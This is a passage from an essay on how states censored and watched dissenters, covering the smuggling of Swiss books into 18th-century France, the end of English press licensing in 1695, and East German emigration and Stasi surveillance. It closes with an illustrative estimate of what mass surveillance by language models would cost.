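Other crates avoided the customs post. The New York Review of Books, in a review of Darnton's *A Literary Tour de France*, describes porters carrying bales of unbound books over the mountain passes. History Today's review of the same book also describes corrupt border officials and smugglers who sold "insurance". For a share of the cargo's value, an insurer promised to get it across the Jura, the range between Neuchâtel and France, and compensated the owner if customs men seized it. Inspectors had an incentive to seize books because they received a reward and part of the goods.

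Evasion did not raise book prices enough to stop the trade. An unsigned memorandum to the French government, quoted in Darnton's 1971 article, complained that the Swiss sold books for three-quarters of a sou to one sou a sheet, while a Paris publisher often made no profit at two or three. If a 400-page octavo volume took 25 sheets and weighed a pound unbound, the Swiss price would be at most 25 sous and the Paris price 50 to 75 (there were 20 sous in a livre). The two insurance rates in the table are illustrations.

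| Cost of getting the volume into France | Rate | Added to a price of 25 sous | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight from Neuchâtel to Nice | 13 livres 8 sous per hundredweight | 2.7 sous | 11% |
| Import duty from September 1771 | 60 livres per hundredweight | 12 sous | 48% |
| Import duty from November 1771 | 20 livres per hundredweight | 4 sous | 16% |
| Import duty from October 1773 | 6 livres 10 sous per hundredweight | 1.3 sous | 5% |
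| Insurance at a tenth of value | 10% | 2.5 sous | 10% |
| Insurance at a fifth of value | 20% | 5 sous | 20% |

By these figures, a Swiss volume cost about 40 sous after freight to Nice and the highest duty, still less than one from Paris. Yet Rigaud had found that duty ruinous. The freight quotation proved far too low and covered the journey only as far as Nice. The memorandum also supported the Paris publishers and may have exaggerated how badly the Swiss undercut them. The government abolished the duty in April 1775, after provincial booksellers had protested, and the Swiss then had to pay only for freight and risk.

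The same memorandum lets us estimate how much of a pirate's stock customs would have had to seize to remove his price advantage. The Paris publisher Charles-Joseph Panckoucke needed 11 livres a volume to cover his costs on a new encyclopaedia, while a Swiss pirate could sell the same volume in Paris for 6 and make a good profit. If customs seized some of the pirate's crates, he had to charge more for the rest to recover the loss. Leaving fines aside, his price would have reached 11 livres only when customs was seizing about 45 per cent of his stock. Customs could therefore seize a large share of pirated books and smuggling would still be profitable. Smugglers of banned books could absorb even greater losses, because they had no legal edition to compete with and could raise their prices as far as readers would pay.

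### The order of June 1783

On 12 June 1783 the foreign minister, the comte de Vergennes, ordered customs to send all imported books to the Paris guild for inspection before they went on to their destination. He wanted to stop *libelles*, scandalous pamphlets about the court and especially the queen, which French exiles were printing abroad. He had already sent agents, including a police inspector disguised as an umbrella seller, to buy off or kidnap a group of these exiles in London. In 1782 and 1783 he wrote as many letters to England about this group as about the preliminaries of the peace treaty that ended the American war.

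The order needed no new officers and kept the same seals and permits, but it changed who signed the permits. Provincial dealers had signed them before, and many of them profited from false declarations. Now the Paris guild had to sign, and its members lost money on every pirated book that got in. A crate sent from Geneva to Lyon also had to go through Paris, which cost more than the books were worth.

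Booksellers in Lille reported that imports were rotting in their damp customs house. Those in Lyon, who had been importing 2,000 hundredweight a year, said they had stopped altogether. The STN sent an agent, J.-F. Bornand, to inspect its supply lines. He found that traffic had stopped in Savoy and Franche-Comté, and near Grenoble customs men seized the books in his own trunk. After talking to the dealers in Lyon, he concluded that the firm would have to give up on France. By the middle of 1785 it could not get books even to Avignon, and it had abandoned its attempts to reach Paris through smugglers in five towns.

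Some of this testimony comes from people who were petitioning the government to withdraw the order and had good reason to exaggerate. The French economy was also contracting, and Rigaud and other booksellers complained of poor trade throughout the 1780s. But the STN's accounts support the letters. Simon Burrows and Mark Curran, in *How Swiss was the Société Typographique de Neuchâtel?*, used the accounts to reconstruct the firm's sales and found that France was its largest market until the early 1780s. Its French trade then declined, and it turned towards Italy and northern and eastern Europe. Seaward (2013), in a thesis on French policing of foreign print, also treats 1783 as a turning point. She describes the system as relatively effective and shows that, although Europe was divided, some foreign governments helped French officials manage the press when France asked.

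Other routes may have stayed open. The STN told a contact in Paris that it did not know how the other printers in Neuchâtel, Lausanne and Bern were sending their books, which implies that some still were. It added that it was unwilling to risk confiscation and fines. The order may also have partly defeated its own purpose. Darnton found that the STN seems to have sold more *libelles* after 1783 than before, perhaps because dealers in financial trouble took bigger risks for bigger profits.

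Pirated books that offended nobody had made up much of the traffic, and they had given forbidden works cover. They gave dealers across provincial France a commercial reason to sign false papers, and a crate of Bibles and novels could also hold works by Rousseau. Vergennes closed the route to all of these books at once, which ruined the bookshops of Lyon. A government that could easily pick out the forbidden titles could have stopped them without doing that damage.

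### Darnton and the trade database

How much France read in this way is disputed. Darnton guesses that more than half the books in circulation between 1769 and 1789 came from foreign presses. He also counted orders for forbidden books in the letters of a sample of French booksellers, and found 28,212 copies of 457 titles, according to the design notes of the French Book Trade in Enlightenment Europe project. He argued that the STN's stock could represent the whole trade because publishers around the French border constantly exchanged books.

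Burrows and Curran built that project's database from the STN's own accounts, and their results weaken this argument. Of the more than 400,000 books the firm sent out, 39 per cent went to customers in Switzerland and a little under 37 per cent to France. Between 90 and 95 per cent of them were probably Swiss editions, so the exchanges had not brought in much from the presses of Amsterdam or Liège. Curran (2013) therefore challenges Darnton's use of the archive in *Beyond the Forbidden Best-Sellers of Pre-Revolutionary France*. A paper on the database for the American Historical Association's 2012 meeting argued that the STN could not supply many of the banned books in Darnton's survey and does not deserve its reputation as a clandestine supplier.

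Darnton replies that a count of every sale is "bound to be fatally flawed". Most of the STN's customers tried it once or twice and went back to suppliers nearer home. The accounts record fourteen copies of *Candide* going to Russia and none to Spain, Britain or the Low Countries, which had other sources. At least a quarter of the firm's business was with other Swiss houses, which resold the books to places nobody can now trace. Some of those books must have ended up in France, so 37 per cent is probably too low.

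The two sides are partly measuring different things. The French share of the database comes to about 150,000 books. If the STN had filled every order in Darnton's sample, forbidden works would make up under a fifth of those books, though he did not count the orders of every French dealer. This fits Darnton's remark that the STN did not specialise in such works. Burrows and Curran give good reasons not to treat one Swiss firm as a model of the whole illegal trade, but they do not estimate how many banned books reached French readers by other routes, and neither side has the records to do so. For the fragmentation argument, the size of the trade matters less than whether a particular forbidden work could get through. In Montpellier, several shops sold the *Questions*, in more than one edition.

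### Malesherbes and the choice not to enforce

The open sale of a book in those shops may mean that officials could not stop it or that they did not want to. Guillaume-Chrétien de Lamoignon de Malesherbes ran the Direction de la librairie from 1750 to 1763 and was friendly with many of the writers whose work his censors read. In 1752 the royal council banned the first two volumes of Diderot's *Encyclopédie*. According to Diderot's daughter, Malesherbes warned her father that he was about to order the seizure of his papers, and offered to keep them in his own house, where nobody would look.

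Inderwildi writes that under Malesherbes the authorities tolerated new ideas but relentlessly pursued marginal authors, struggling printers and vulnerable sellers. Negroni's *La médiation politique selon Malesherbes et Rousseau* portrays him as an administrator who looked for compromises between opposed interests, unlike Rousseau, who demanded full respect for freedom of the press. A dissenter with the right salon connections could therefore be treated better than the pedlar who carried his book.

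Malesherbes left office six years before the STN opened, so his sympathies cannot explain how its books got in. His successors' efforts varied. Darnton dates a period of stricter policing to 1771–1774, but Rigaud received most of his Voltaire books in those years, which suggests that the government could not yet stop a determined supplier. In 1783 it succeeded within months because it had taken inspection away from people who gained by cheating. French policing had been weak partly because the crown relied on such inspectors, a problem it could correct once a minister cared enough.

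Jean-Charles-Pierre Lenoir, the chief of police in Paris, recalled that men at court had *libelles* printed or protected the people who printed them. His officers could arrest only the sellers and pedlars, who often did not know who had written them. He thought the laws against such pamphlets were ineffective in the years before the Revolution. Lenoir was willing to act, but the government he served was divided, and some of its most powerful members wanted the pamphlets to circulate.

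Officials' willingness to enforce the law also depended on how much trouble enforcement would cause. Malesherbes told the police to confiscate obscene books but to ignore merely licentious ones. According to MDWiki's *Guillaume-Chrétien de Lamoignon de Malesherbes*, he feared that otherwise they would seize most of many shopkeepers' stock. Because this tolerance rested on the trouble that enforcement caused, it would probably end if the police could find the offending titles easily and precisely. Malesherbes also protected Diderot by taking in the *Encyclopédie* papers in 1752, when he was in charge of the search for them, so better search methods would not have uncovered them.

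## England after 1695: a stronger state that censored less

Until 1695 England controlled its press much as France did, with licensers who read books before publication and a guild that helped to enforce the rules. Parliament then let the system lapse. Over the next century the English government became one of the most effective tax collectors in Europe, with a large staff of salaried officials. Dissenters found it easier to publish as the state grew stronger, which is the opposite of what we would expect if weak government had been what protected them.

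### The Licensing Act and its critics

The Licensing Act of 1662 required a licenser's approval before almost anything could be printed. Publishers also had to enter each title in the register of the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers, whose officers could order searches of members' houses. Foreign books could enter only through London unless they had a special licence, and customs officers there had to hold them until a member of the company and a scholar chosen by the bishops had inspected them. Vergennes's order of 1783 similarly gave the inspection of imports to a guild that lost money on them.

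The Act lapsed in 1679. Parliament revived it in 1685 and by the 1690s was renewing it for short periods. In February 1695 the House of Commons refused to include it in a bill to continue various expiring laws. The House of Lords put it back, and on 17 April Edward Clarke, the member for Taunton, reported eighteen reasons for leaving it out. The Journal of the House of Commons, *Volume 11*, prints them in full. The Lords gave way the next day, and the Act expired in May.

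Few of the reasons concern freedom of expression. The first was that the Act "in no-wise answered the End for which it was made". The purpose stated in its preamble was to stop seditious and treasonable printing, but the Act set no penalty for that and left offenders to the ordinary courts, while imposing heavy penalties in matters that concerned neither church nor state. Other reasons were about trade. The company had a monopoly on most of the classical authors and sold scholars bad editions at high prices. Books waiting at the custom house could get wet and rot, a problem the booksellers of Lille also complained of in 1783. A customs officer could lose his job for opening a packet of books before the inspectors came, even though he had to open it to know that it held books.

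Two of the reasons do concern the power to suppress books. The Act let the king's messengers search any house, including a lord's, by day or night if they suspected it held unlicensed books. It also banned "offensive" books without defining the word. The Commons said that if James II, the Catholic king who had fled in 1688, were still on the throne, books against Catholicism would have counted as offensive. (The Journal's text has a stray "not" here that reverses the sense.) Members of Parliament had seen how easily a censor's powers could pass to their enemies, which gave them a selfish reason to abolish those powers.

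### Locke and the printer's name

Clarke took many of his arguments from his friend, the philosopher John Locke, who had written a memorandum on the Act in 1694. The legal historian Ronan Deazley (2008) shows in *Commentary on Locke's Second Treatise on Government (1690)* how closely the two documents match. Locke mentioned the "liberty to print", but he directed most of his anger at the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers". He thought it absurd that anyone alive could own the works of authors who had died before the invention of printing, and suggested limiting a publisher's rights to fifty or seventy years.

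Locke wanted every book to carry the name of its printer or bookseller, who would answer for its contents as if he had written it, unless he could produce the person who had given it to him. A government with such a rule would not need to read books before they were printed, because it could find someone to punish afterwards. The rule would have made it much harder to stay unidentified, the first of the five steps.

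Clarke put the idea into a bill in March 1695. It would have required notice of every new press and the printer's name and place of printing on every work, and banned the sale of any work without a name. It would also have kept licensing for books on religion, law, history and affairs of state. The bill failed mainly because it did nothing to protect the booksellers' rights in their copies. The Stationers petitioned that they would be "utterly ruined", and the bill was still in committee when the session ended.

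The Literary Encyclopedia's *Lapse of the Licensing Act* (2005) attributes the lapse mainly to Parliament's dislike of the monopoly. EBSCO describes it as deliberate inaction by the Commons, since each renewal had brought out more complaints. These accounts are compatible, and neither requires a majority in favour of a free press. Parliament ended licensing because of a guild's abuses, and a dispute about copyright then kept it from replacing licensing with compulsory identification.

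### What the government could still punish

The month the Act expired, the Lords Justices, who governed while William III was abroad, declared that seditious libel was still a crime at common law. The secretaries of state kept issuing warrants to arrest suspects. Either house of Parliament could also summon and jail a printer for reporting its debates. Twelve attempts to restore some kind of regulation by statute followed over the next ten years. Only one succeeded, a 1698 law against blasphemy that made it an offence for anyone brought up as a Christian to deny the Trinity. Servetus's denial of the Trinity would have broken this law, but the penalty was the loss of public office and, for a second offence, three years in prison.

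The change mattered because a licenser can stop a book before anyone reads it, while a libel prosecution begins after copies are circulating and needs a defendant. In December 1702 Daniel Defoe anonymously published *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters*, a satire on churchmen who wanted to crush the Protestant sects. The government soon learned that he had written it and offered a £50 reward, publishing a description that mentioned his hooked nose, grey eyes and the mole near his mouth. He hid for months until an informer gave him away. By the time he stood in the pillory in July 1703, the pamphlet was famous.

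Prosecutions on this scale were uncommon. Deazley writes that for about fifteen years the government rarely acted unless Parliament pressed it or a critic was especially persistent. Robert Stephens, the official who hunted illegal printing, could not keep track of everything that appeared. Kazan reports in a student thesis that newspaper sales reached 44,000 copies a week, and that controversial books on religion followed almost at once, including Locke's *The Reasonableness of Christianity* and John Toland's *Christianity Not Mysterious*.

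From 1712 the government also taxed newspapers at a halfpenny or a penny a copy, depending on size, and charged a shilling for every advertisement. The stamp duty raised money and made cheap papers harder to sell. It was the only form of press control that drew directly on the state's new strength in taxation, but it taxed loyal and hostile papers alike, and the clerks stamped blank sheets without knowing what printers would put on them.

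### The growth of taxation

Patrick O'Brien (2008), in *The History, Nature and Economic Significance of an Exceptional Fiscal State*, estimates that the crown took 3 to 4 per cent of national income in taxes just before James II fled. The share had hardly passed 5 per cent during the wars against the Dutch. Between 1688 and the peace of 1815, national output roughly tripled in real terms, while tax receipts rose about fifteenfold. If both figures allow for inflation, the share grew about fivefold, to between 15 and 20 per cent.

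Much of the work of building a stronger administration came before licensing lapsed. Earlier kings had leased the right to collect taxes to private financiers, a practice known as tax farming. Johnson and Koyama (2014), in *Tax farming and the origins of state capacity in England and France*, describe how the crown ended this for customs duties in 1671 and for the excise, a tax on goods such as beer, in 1683. So when the government revived the Licensing Act in 1685, it already had its own tax service. According to lecture notes from the University of Warwick, excise staff made up a third of all government officials by 1725, and by 1783 Britain had more tax collectors than Anglican clergymen.

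Karaman and Pamuk (2013), in *Different Paths to the Modern State in Europe*, compared countries by dividing central taxes per head by an unskilled worker's daily wage. By this measure, most European governments in the early sixteenth century took less than five days' wages per head a year. The table shows their figures for the late eighteenth century alongside each state's treatment of the press.

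| State | Central taxes per head, late 1700s | Growth in taxes per head, measured in silver | Licensing before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch Republic | More than 20 days' wages | More than doubled in the 17th and 18th centuries | No national system, though authorities banned some books |
| England | 10–20 days' wages | More than 20 times since the mid-1500s | Ended in 1695 |
| France | 10–20 days' wages | 8 times since the mid-1500s | Continued until the Revolution |

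The bands are wide and include only revenue that reached the central treasury, but they are enough to show that heavy taxation and strict censorship did not go together. Spain was also in the 10-to-20-day band, and it still had the Inquisition.

The Dutch Republic, where Bayle lived and Spinoza published, is a less clean test than England. It seems to support the English case, since it had the heaviest taxes and some of the loosest censorship in Europe. But it was a federation of seven provinces that shared the cost of defence and had no central authority that could easily have censored books nationwide. A book that one town banned might appear in the next, so the republic was itself fragmented, as Europe was on a larger scale.

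Karaman and Pamuk's main result is that in wartime, governments with representative assemblies raised taxes more successfully in urban, commercial economies, because merchants who had a say in government were more willing to pay. These assemblies may also have had their own reasons to dislike censorship. In England, the Parliament that voted money for the war against France also refused to renew the Licensing Act. High taxes and a freer press may therefore share a cause, rather than one having caused the other.

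### Johnson and Koyama on strong states and toleration

The economists Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama go further and argue that stronger states made toleration possible. In *Persecution and Toleration* (2019), they argue that a weak state cannot apply one law to everyone, so it governs through groups and relies on "identity rules", which give people different rights according to their religion or status. A weak state also needs an easy way to persuade people to obey. Religion provides one, and in return the ruler enforces the church's doctrine. Such a ruler may leave a minority alone while that is useful, but he may also gain from persecuting it, and he can do little to stop others from attacking it.

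In their account, some European states became able after about 1600 to raise large revenues and enforce their own laws. Treating each group differently was now more trouble than it was worth, so these governments moved towards rules that applied to everyone. They also depended less on the church for their authority, so heretics threatened them less. *Identity, Religion, and the State* (Coşgel, Langlois and Miceli, 2020) summarises the theory as a move from one stable arrangement, conditional toleration under a weak state, to another, religious toleration under a strong one.

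The lapse of licensing fits this theory quite well. The Licensing Act was full of identity rules. It gave bishops and members of one London company powers that other people lacked, and it exempted a single printer, John Streater, by name. The last of the Commons' eighteen reasons was that they saw no cause to treat Streater differently from the king's other subjects. The law of seditious libel, which remained in force, was harsh but applied to everyone.

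Other parts of the English record fit less well. In a 2019 Cato Unbound debate, *The Perks and Perils of Having a State-Run Church*, the political scientist James Robinson objected that England's rulers in this period still relied on religion to justify their authority. England kept an established church, and it passed the blasphemy law three years after press licensing lapsed.

The historian Hans Eicholz raised two more objections in the same debate. In *Realizing Religious Liberty* (2019), he asked what had caused the shift to general rules, and pointed out that Johnson and Koyama's own history is full of competition between princes, prelates and cities. If that competition caused the shift, their theory leads back to the fragmentation argument. In a later contribution to Cato Unbound (2019), he questioned their definition of capacity. A state that effectively enforces identity rules is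 carrying out its decisions, so it is unclear why it should count as weak.

France under Louis XIV supports this second objection. His ministers united the main tax farms under a single company, standardised accounts and currency, and overrode the rights of local lords. In 1685, with these reforms well advanced, he revoked the edict that had protected French Protestants and used soldiers to make them convert. A weaker king would have found that harder. Johnson and Koyama can answer that France still had a patchwork of local laws and that the state never collected the farmed taxes itself. But if a state counts as strong only once it applies general rules, the theory becomes true by definition.

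### Taxing goods and watching people

A simpler reason England doesn't prove that dissenters can do well under a powerful state is that the English state had not become powerful in the relevant way. O'Brien stresses that propertied Englishmen insisted on keeping the government ignorant of their incomes and wealth. Poll and hearth taxes, which needed officials to assess households, disappeared after 1697. The land tax used old quotas for each county, and local gentlemen decided who paid what. Ministers turned to taxes on goods because Parliament would not let them inspect people. England had no general income tax until 1799.

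Even the excise, which sent officers into breweries and shops, had a smaller presence inland than historians once thought. John Brewer's *The Sinews of Power* (1989) made the travelling exciseman the symbol of the new state. In *Dissecting the Sinews of Power*, Dal Bó, Hutková and colleagues (2025) used the original accounts and found that the excise also fell on imports such as tea and tobacco. Taxes on overseas trade supplied about 40 per cent of revenue from taxed goods early in the eighteenth century and more than half around 1800, and officials collected much of that money in the port of London. Public revenue also went mainly to war rather than policing. A review of Brewer's book in the New York Review of Books put war's share at between half and three quarters.

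English ministers had some means of watching their critics. An act of 1711 let a secretary of state open letters by warrant, and the search for Defoe shows that ministers could pursue one man with determination. But they had nothing like d'Hémery's files on hundreds of writers. France, whose taxes were in a similar range to England's, used some of its capacity to maintain censors, inspectors and informers.

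The Commons' first reason also limits what the English case can prove. By their own account, the law they gave up had failed to stop seditious printing, and it is easier to give up a power that does not work. Nobody in 1695 had to decide whether to abandon a system that reliably found the author of every pamphlet, though Clarke's bill suggests that many members would have liked to have one.

England therefore shows that a government's capacity to suppress dissent and its will to do so can change separately, so a rise in capacity alone does not predict less dissent. It does not show that dissent would survive effective surveillance. The will to suppress dissent also varied from place to place under the same crown. According to the Review, one of Brewer's central points is that England enjoyed considerable liberty while exporting despotism to Ireland and India. In 1697, when Toland was living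 in Dublin, the Irish parliament had his book burned and ordered his arrest, and he escaped by going back to England.

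## East Germany: a closed border beside a rival power

East Germany's government wanted to suppress dissent and, by the end, had one of the largest secret police forces in the world relative to its population. West Germany, a richer and hostile rival next door, shared a language with East Germany and treated East Germans as its own citizens, so being let in elsewhere, the third of the five steps, was about as easy as it has ever been. But this welcome protected dissenters only if they could leave, as many did until 1961.

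### Closing the border

German History in Documents and Images' *Fluchtbewegung (1950-1963)* reports that about 2.7 million people went west between 1949 and August 1961. Some 330,000 of them left in 1953, the year Soviet tanks put down a workers' uprising. Hartmut Wendt's count of 3.85 million for 1950 to 1961, reproduced in Zeitzeugen Brandenburg's *Fluchtbewegung aus der DDR und dem Ostsektor von Berlin 1950 bis 1988* (2025), also includes people East Germany did not class as illegal refugees. Most of those who left were not strictly dissenters. Many were young or skilled, and the numbers rose again in 1960 when the government forced farmers into collectives.

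The East German government first tried to stop people from leaving without closing the border in Berlin. In May 1952 it shut the border with West Germany and created a restricted zone five kilometres deep, but people could still cross from East to West Berlin. In May 1960 Erich Mielke, who ran the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, gave every department the task of preventing escapes and assigned the whole informer network to it. Münkel (2015), in *Staatssicherheit*, a collection of essays on the Stasi, reports that the great majority of those who wanted to leave still succeeded, mostly through Berlin.

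On 13 August 1961 the East German government sealed the border around West Berlin. The barrier cut departures by almost 90 per cent, from 199,188 in 1960 to 21,365 in 1962, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Deutsch-deutsche Übersiedlungsstatistik (1961–1990)*. More than a year of intensified surveillance before the closure had failed to do this.

At first, people still got through the barrier. More than 300 border guards deserted to the West before the end of 1961, and other people crossed with forged or borrowed Western papers or hid in cars. From 1964, Stasi officers in border guards' uniforms did all the passport checks. The Stasi also recruited informers among the guards, and the ordinary police patrolled the country behind the border. The table gives selected years from German History in Documents and Images' *Statistics on East German Resettlers, Refugees, and Escapees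 (1961–1990)*.

| Year | All departures | Legal emigrants | Refugees through third countries and by other routes | Escapes across the border barriers | Prisoners ransomed by West Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 19,573 | 13,188 | 5,182 | 1,203 | 554 |
| 1973 | 15,189 | 8,667 | 4,680 | 1,842 | 631 |
| 1980 | 12,763 | 8,775 | 2,552 | 424 | 1,036 |
| 1985 | 24,912 | 18,752 | 3,324 | 160 | 2,669 |
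| 1988 | 39,832 | 29,033 | 9,115 | 590 | 1,048 |

(In the earlier years the total seems to include ransomed prisoners under the other headings, and in the later years it mostly adds them separately.)

Only about 14,900 people got across the barriers from 1967 to 1988, fewer than 700 a year. Most of those who left after 1961 had permission. Görtemaker (2024), in *Republikflucht und Ausreisen*, puts all departures from 1961 to 1988 at about 605,000, of which some 400,000 were legal. Most of the legal departures were by pensioners and people on disability pensions, whom the state was most willing to let go because it no longer needed their work.

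Well over 100,000 people tried to escape between 1961 and 1988, and more than 600 of them died, according to *Victims of the Wall*, a page on the city of Berlin's website. Chronik der Mauer's *Victims at the Wall* counts at least 140 deaths at the Berlin Wall, plus at least 251 travellers who died before, during or after checks at the crossings. For the longer border between the two states, the Berlin Wall Foundation gives at least 260 deaths, while a study at the Free University of Berlin found 327. On these figures, fewer than one in a hundred attempts ended in death. People who failed to escape were much more likely to be imprisoned than killed. In 1988 the courts tried 2,572 people after Stasi investigations and convicted 1,173 of them of crossing the border illegally or trying to.

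### Prisoners for money

West Germany could still help some people who had failed to get out. In 1963 it paid 205,000 marks for the release of eight political prisoners, and the next year it agreed to pay 37 million marks for 884. The two governments later settled on a flat rate of 95,847 marks per prisoner. By 1989 West Germany had bought the freedom of more than 33,000 prisoners. Including payments for 215,000 exit permits, it spent about 3.4 billion marks. East German courts passed about 87,000 political sentences in the same period, so more than a third of political prisoners got out this way.

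West Germany had more success in freeing prisoners than Campanella's foreign patrons because it could offer hard currency, which East Germany badly needed. The trade also suited the jailers because it removed critics from the country. Mielke told his officers in 1987 that he let prisoners go "because I think economically for our republic". After 1982 the number of people arrested after applying to emigrate rose so steeply that many suspected the Stasi of arresting them to sell them. In the 1960s about 40 per cent of the ransomed prisoners went back to their homes in East Germany, many without ever learning that anyone had paid for them.

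People who reached the West were not always safe there. Before the Wall went up, the Stasi kidnapped about 400 people from West Germany and West Berlin. One of them, Karl Wilhelm Fricke, a critic of the regime, was held in East German prisons from 1955 to 1959. In the 1980s the Stasi harassed the exiled writer Jürgen Fuchs in West Berlin. Courts later established at least three attempts to murder people in the West, all of whom survived. The Stasi frightened individuals this way, but it reached very few of the millions who had left.

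Exiles who could get on the air could reach people at home more easily than Voltaire's publishers had. East Germans could receive West German television, and customs officers could not intercept a broadcast as they could a shipment of books. The Stasi jammed some radio signals, but only at certain times and places.

### How the Stasi watched people

By 1988 the Stasi had 91,015 full-time staff, according to BStU, the federal office that took over its files. That was about one for every 180 inhabitants, compared with one KGB employee for almost 600 people in the Soviet Union. The Stasi had only about 16,000 staff in 1956. It grew fastest between 1968 and 1982, when better relations with West Germany brought visiting relatives, foreign correspondents and far more letters into the country. The government responded to each new contact with more surveillance, until a shortage of money slowed the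 Stasi's growth after 1983.

The ratio somewhat overstates how many people were watching dissenters. The 91,015 staff included passport officers, guards and the saleswomen who served the party leaders' housing estate. From the 1960s, only a fairly small part of the staff worked on opponents, critical writers and the churches, while more and more of the rest worked on mass surveillance and its paperwork.

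The staff also ran about 189,000 informers, 173,000 of them in domestic work, by Stasi-Mediathek's count. The Stasi used them to find out what people said in bars and at family parties, since nobody would complain openly. An informer usually signed a pledge, chose a cover name and met a Stasi officer in a borrowed flat. The Stasi rarely used blackmail because it had found that people it coerced were unreliable. About half the informers belonged to the ruling party, which made them easier to recruit but less likely to hear anything from its critics. Fewer than 4,000 were assigned to infiltrate groups that the Stasi considered hostile, and it dropped others because they produced nothing useful.

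Stasi staff in postal uniforms read mail in secret rooms inside the country's 15 letter-sorting offices, according to Stasi-Mediathek. They picked out letters by address, handwriting or appearance. They steamed the letters open, copied anything of interest, glued them shut and tried to return them to the post within twelve hours. In the 1980s they also stole money and valuables worth tens of millions of marks from the mail.

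According to an internal Stasi thesis, one reader could get through about 800 letters a day. In an eight-hour shift, that would allow 36 seconds for each letter, including time to decipher the handwriting. Arno Polzin, who wrote the chapter on mail and telephones in Münkel's book, doubts that anyone kept this up. The Leipzig office had machines that could open and reseal 1,000 letters a shift, but if every district had worked at that rate, the Stasi would have had too few people to read them. In the late 1980s it could also tap at most 4,000 domestic phone calls at once, and it had nowhere near enough staff to analyse them.

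The Stasi recorded the results in card files. BStU's *About the Archives* lists about 12 kilometres of cards from some 5,700 separate indexes, and 111 kilometres of documents. An officer who wanted everything the Stasi knew about one person might have had to look in several places.

In the 1950s a confirmed suspicion usually led to an arrest. By the 1980s the government wanted to look respectable abroad, and the Stasi more often used *Zersetzung*, or decomposition. It spread rumours about a critic, arranged failures at work and set members of a group against each other. Kant had expected rivalry with other states to make rulers relax their restrictions, and foreign opinion did lead to fewer trials of opponents. But the government replaced some of those trials with methods that foreigners were less likely to notice and that required detailed knowledge of each victim's private life.

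### The lasting effects of informers

Some parts of East Germany had many more informers per head than others, so economists can study how the surveillance affected people. The Stasi may have recruited more heavily in places that were already restless or poor, which would distort a simple comparison. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) therefore compares places on either side of administrative borders, where living conditions were similar but the density of informers differed. It combines this with an instrumental variable, a method that uses only the variation produced by an outside cause. Here that cause was how the Stasi organised itself, which affected the number of informers in a place but should have had no other connection with how its people fared after 1990.

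They found that places with more informers had less trust in other people and in institutions after reunification, and that the difference persisted. An earlier version, *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2016), also found less social activity, less self-employment, higher unemployment and more people moving away through the 1990s and 2000s.

The result depends on the borders having no other effect, such as through differences in how local party officials ran the economy. Migration could also distort it. If the more trusting or enterprising people left heavily watched areas, those who stayed would be less trusting or enterprising on average, even if nobody had changed. The number of registered informers is also a rough measure of surveillance. Bernd Florath argues in Münkel's book that the count shows little about how deeply the Stasi penetrated society, because some informers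 only lent a flat while others reported on every neighbour.

The study also cannot separate the effect of being watched from the effect of being betrayed. East Germans who later read their files sometimes found that a friend had written the reports. If these betrayals destroyed trust, software that reads messages might damage it less. But software could do more harm if people withdrew because they expected someone to be listening, since it can monitor everyone. The study compared more and less watched parts of the same country, so it does not measure the harm that the whole country shared.

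### Hungary opens its border

In 1989 the system failed at a border that East Germany did not control. East Germans could take holidays in Hungary, a communist ally that had kept them from going on to Austria. The introduction to Stasi-Mediathek's *Übersicht zur Entwicklung der Bereiche Reiseverkehr, ständige Ausreise und Republikflucht* describes how Hungary began to take down its border installations in May and let East Germans cross in September. Many people already wanted to leave. According to Stasi-Mediathek's text of the Stasi document itself, dated 20 October, 160,785 people had applied to emigrate under the latest travel rules by the end of September, 86,150 of them successfully. In all of 1989, 343,854 people left.

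The party leadership told the Stasi to stop people from fleeing through Hungary without interfering with ordinary holidays, which would have made the public angrier. This proved impossible because people planning to escape applied for the same trips as people going on holiday to Lake Balaton.

The economist Albert Hirschman examined what followed in his 1993 essay *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*. He had long contrasted exit, or leaving, with voice, or staying and complaining. Exit had usually weakened voice, because people who can leave have less reason to protest, and when the angriest citizens go, fewer people remain to organise protests. East Germany fitted this pattern for most of its history. Emigration and the sale of prisoners to West Germany removed critics, so West Germany helped the people it rescued but weakened the opposition in the East.

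In 1989 emigration and protest grew together. The mass departures showed people who had meant to stay that the state was in serious trouble. In Leipzig some demonstrators chanted that they wanted to get out, and others answered that they were staying. From late September, would-be emigrants, civil rights activists and people who had never attracted attention before joined the same marches. The government could no longer reduce opposition by letting its critics leave, because departures gave others a reason to protest.

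Mass departures and protest had coincided once before, in 1953, when a record number of people left and workers rose up across the country. The government survived because Soviet tanks suppressed the uprising. In 1989 the Soviet forces stayed in their barracks. Hirschman's argument explains well why protest grew so quickly, but the two together would probably not have brought the government down if Moscow had still been willing to defend it.

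The Stasi's analysts knew that discontent was rising, so lack of information was not the main reason the Stasi failed. They did underestimate the civil rights groups, which they thought were marginal and under control. Better software might have corrected that mistake and identified some of the holidaymakers who planned to escape, but it could not have made Hungary guard its border. East Germany had kept its people in for 28 years partly because its allies cooperated. When Hungary stopped cooperating, division between states again helped people who wanted to leave.

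### What it would cost to read everything

The Stasi's shortage of readers is the problem that language models most obviously solve. The following calculation is an illustration based on assumed quantities and prices, not a published estimate. It assumes that a model reads 20,000 tokens (word fragments) a day for each of 16 million people, roughly East Germany's population. That is about 15,000 words per person, enough for their messages, calls and a good deal of recorded conversation.

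A person would need about an hour to read 15,000 words. Reading that many words from every East German would take 16 million hours a day, or two million people working eight-hour shifts, 22 times the Stasi's entire staff. To do the same work, a language model would have to process 320 billion tokens a day. At an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens, that would cost $32,000 a day, or about $12 million a year. Prices vary greatly between models, so the table also shows the cost at ten and a hundred times that price.

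| Assumed price per million tokens | Cost per day | Cost per year | Yearly cost divided by 91,015, the Stasi's full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $32,000 | $11.7 million | $128 |
| $1 | $320,000 | $117 million | $1,283 |
| $10 | $3.2 million | $1.17 billion | $12,833 |

The last column shows the average salary at which the payroll would cost the same as the model. At the lowest model price, that salary is $128 a year. A present-day force of the Stasi's size with an average salary of $20,000 would cost $1.8 billion a year, more than the model would at even the highest price. A government could also use a cheap model for everything and pass the most suspicious 1 per cent to one priced at $10 per million tokens, which would cost about $23 million a year in total.

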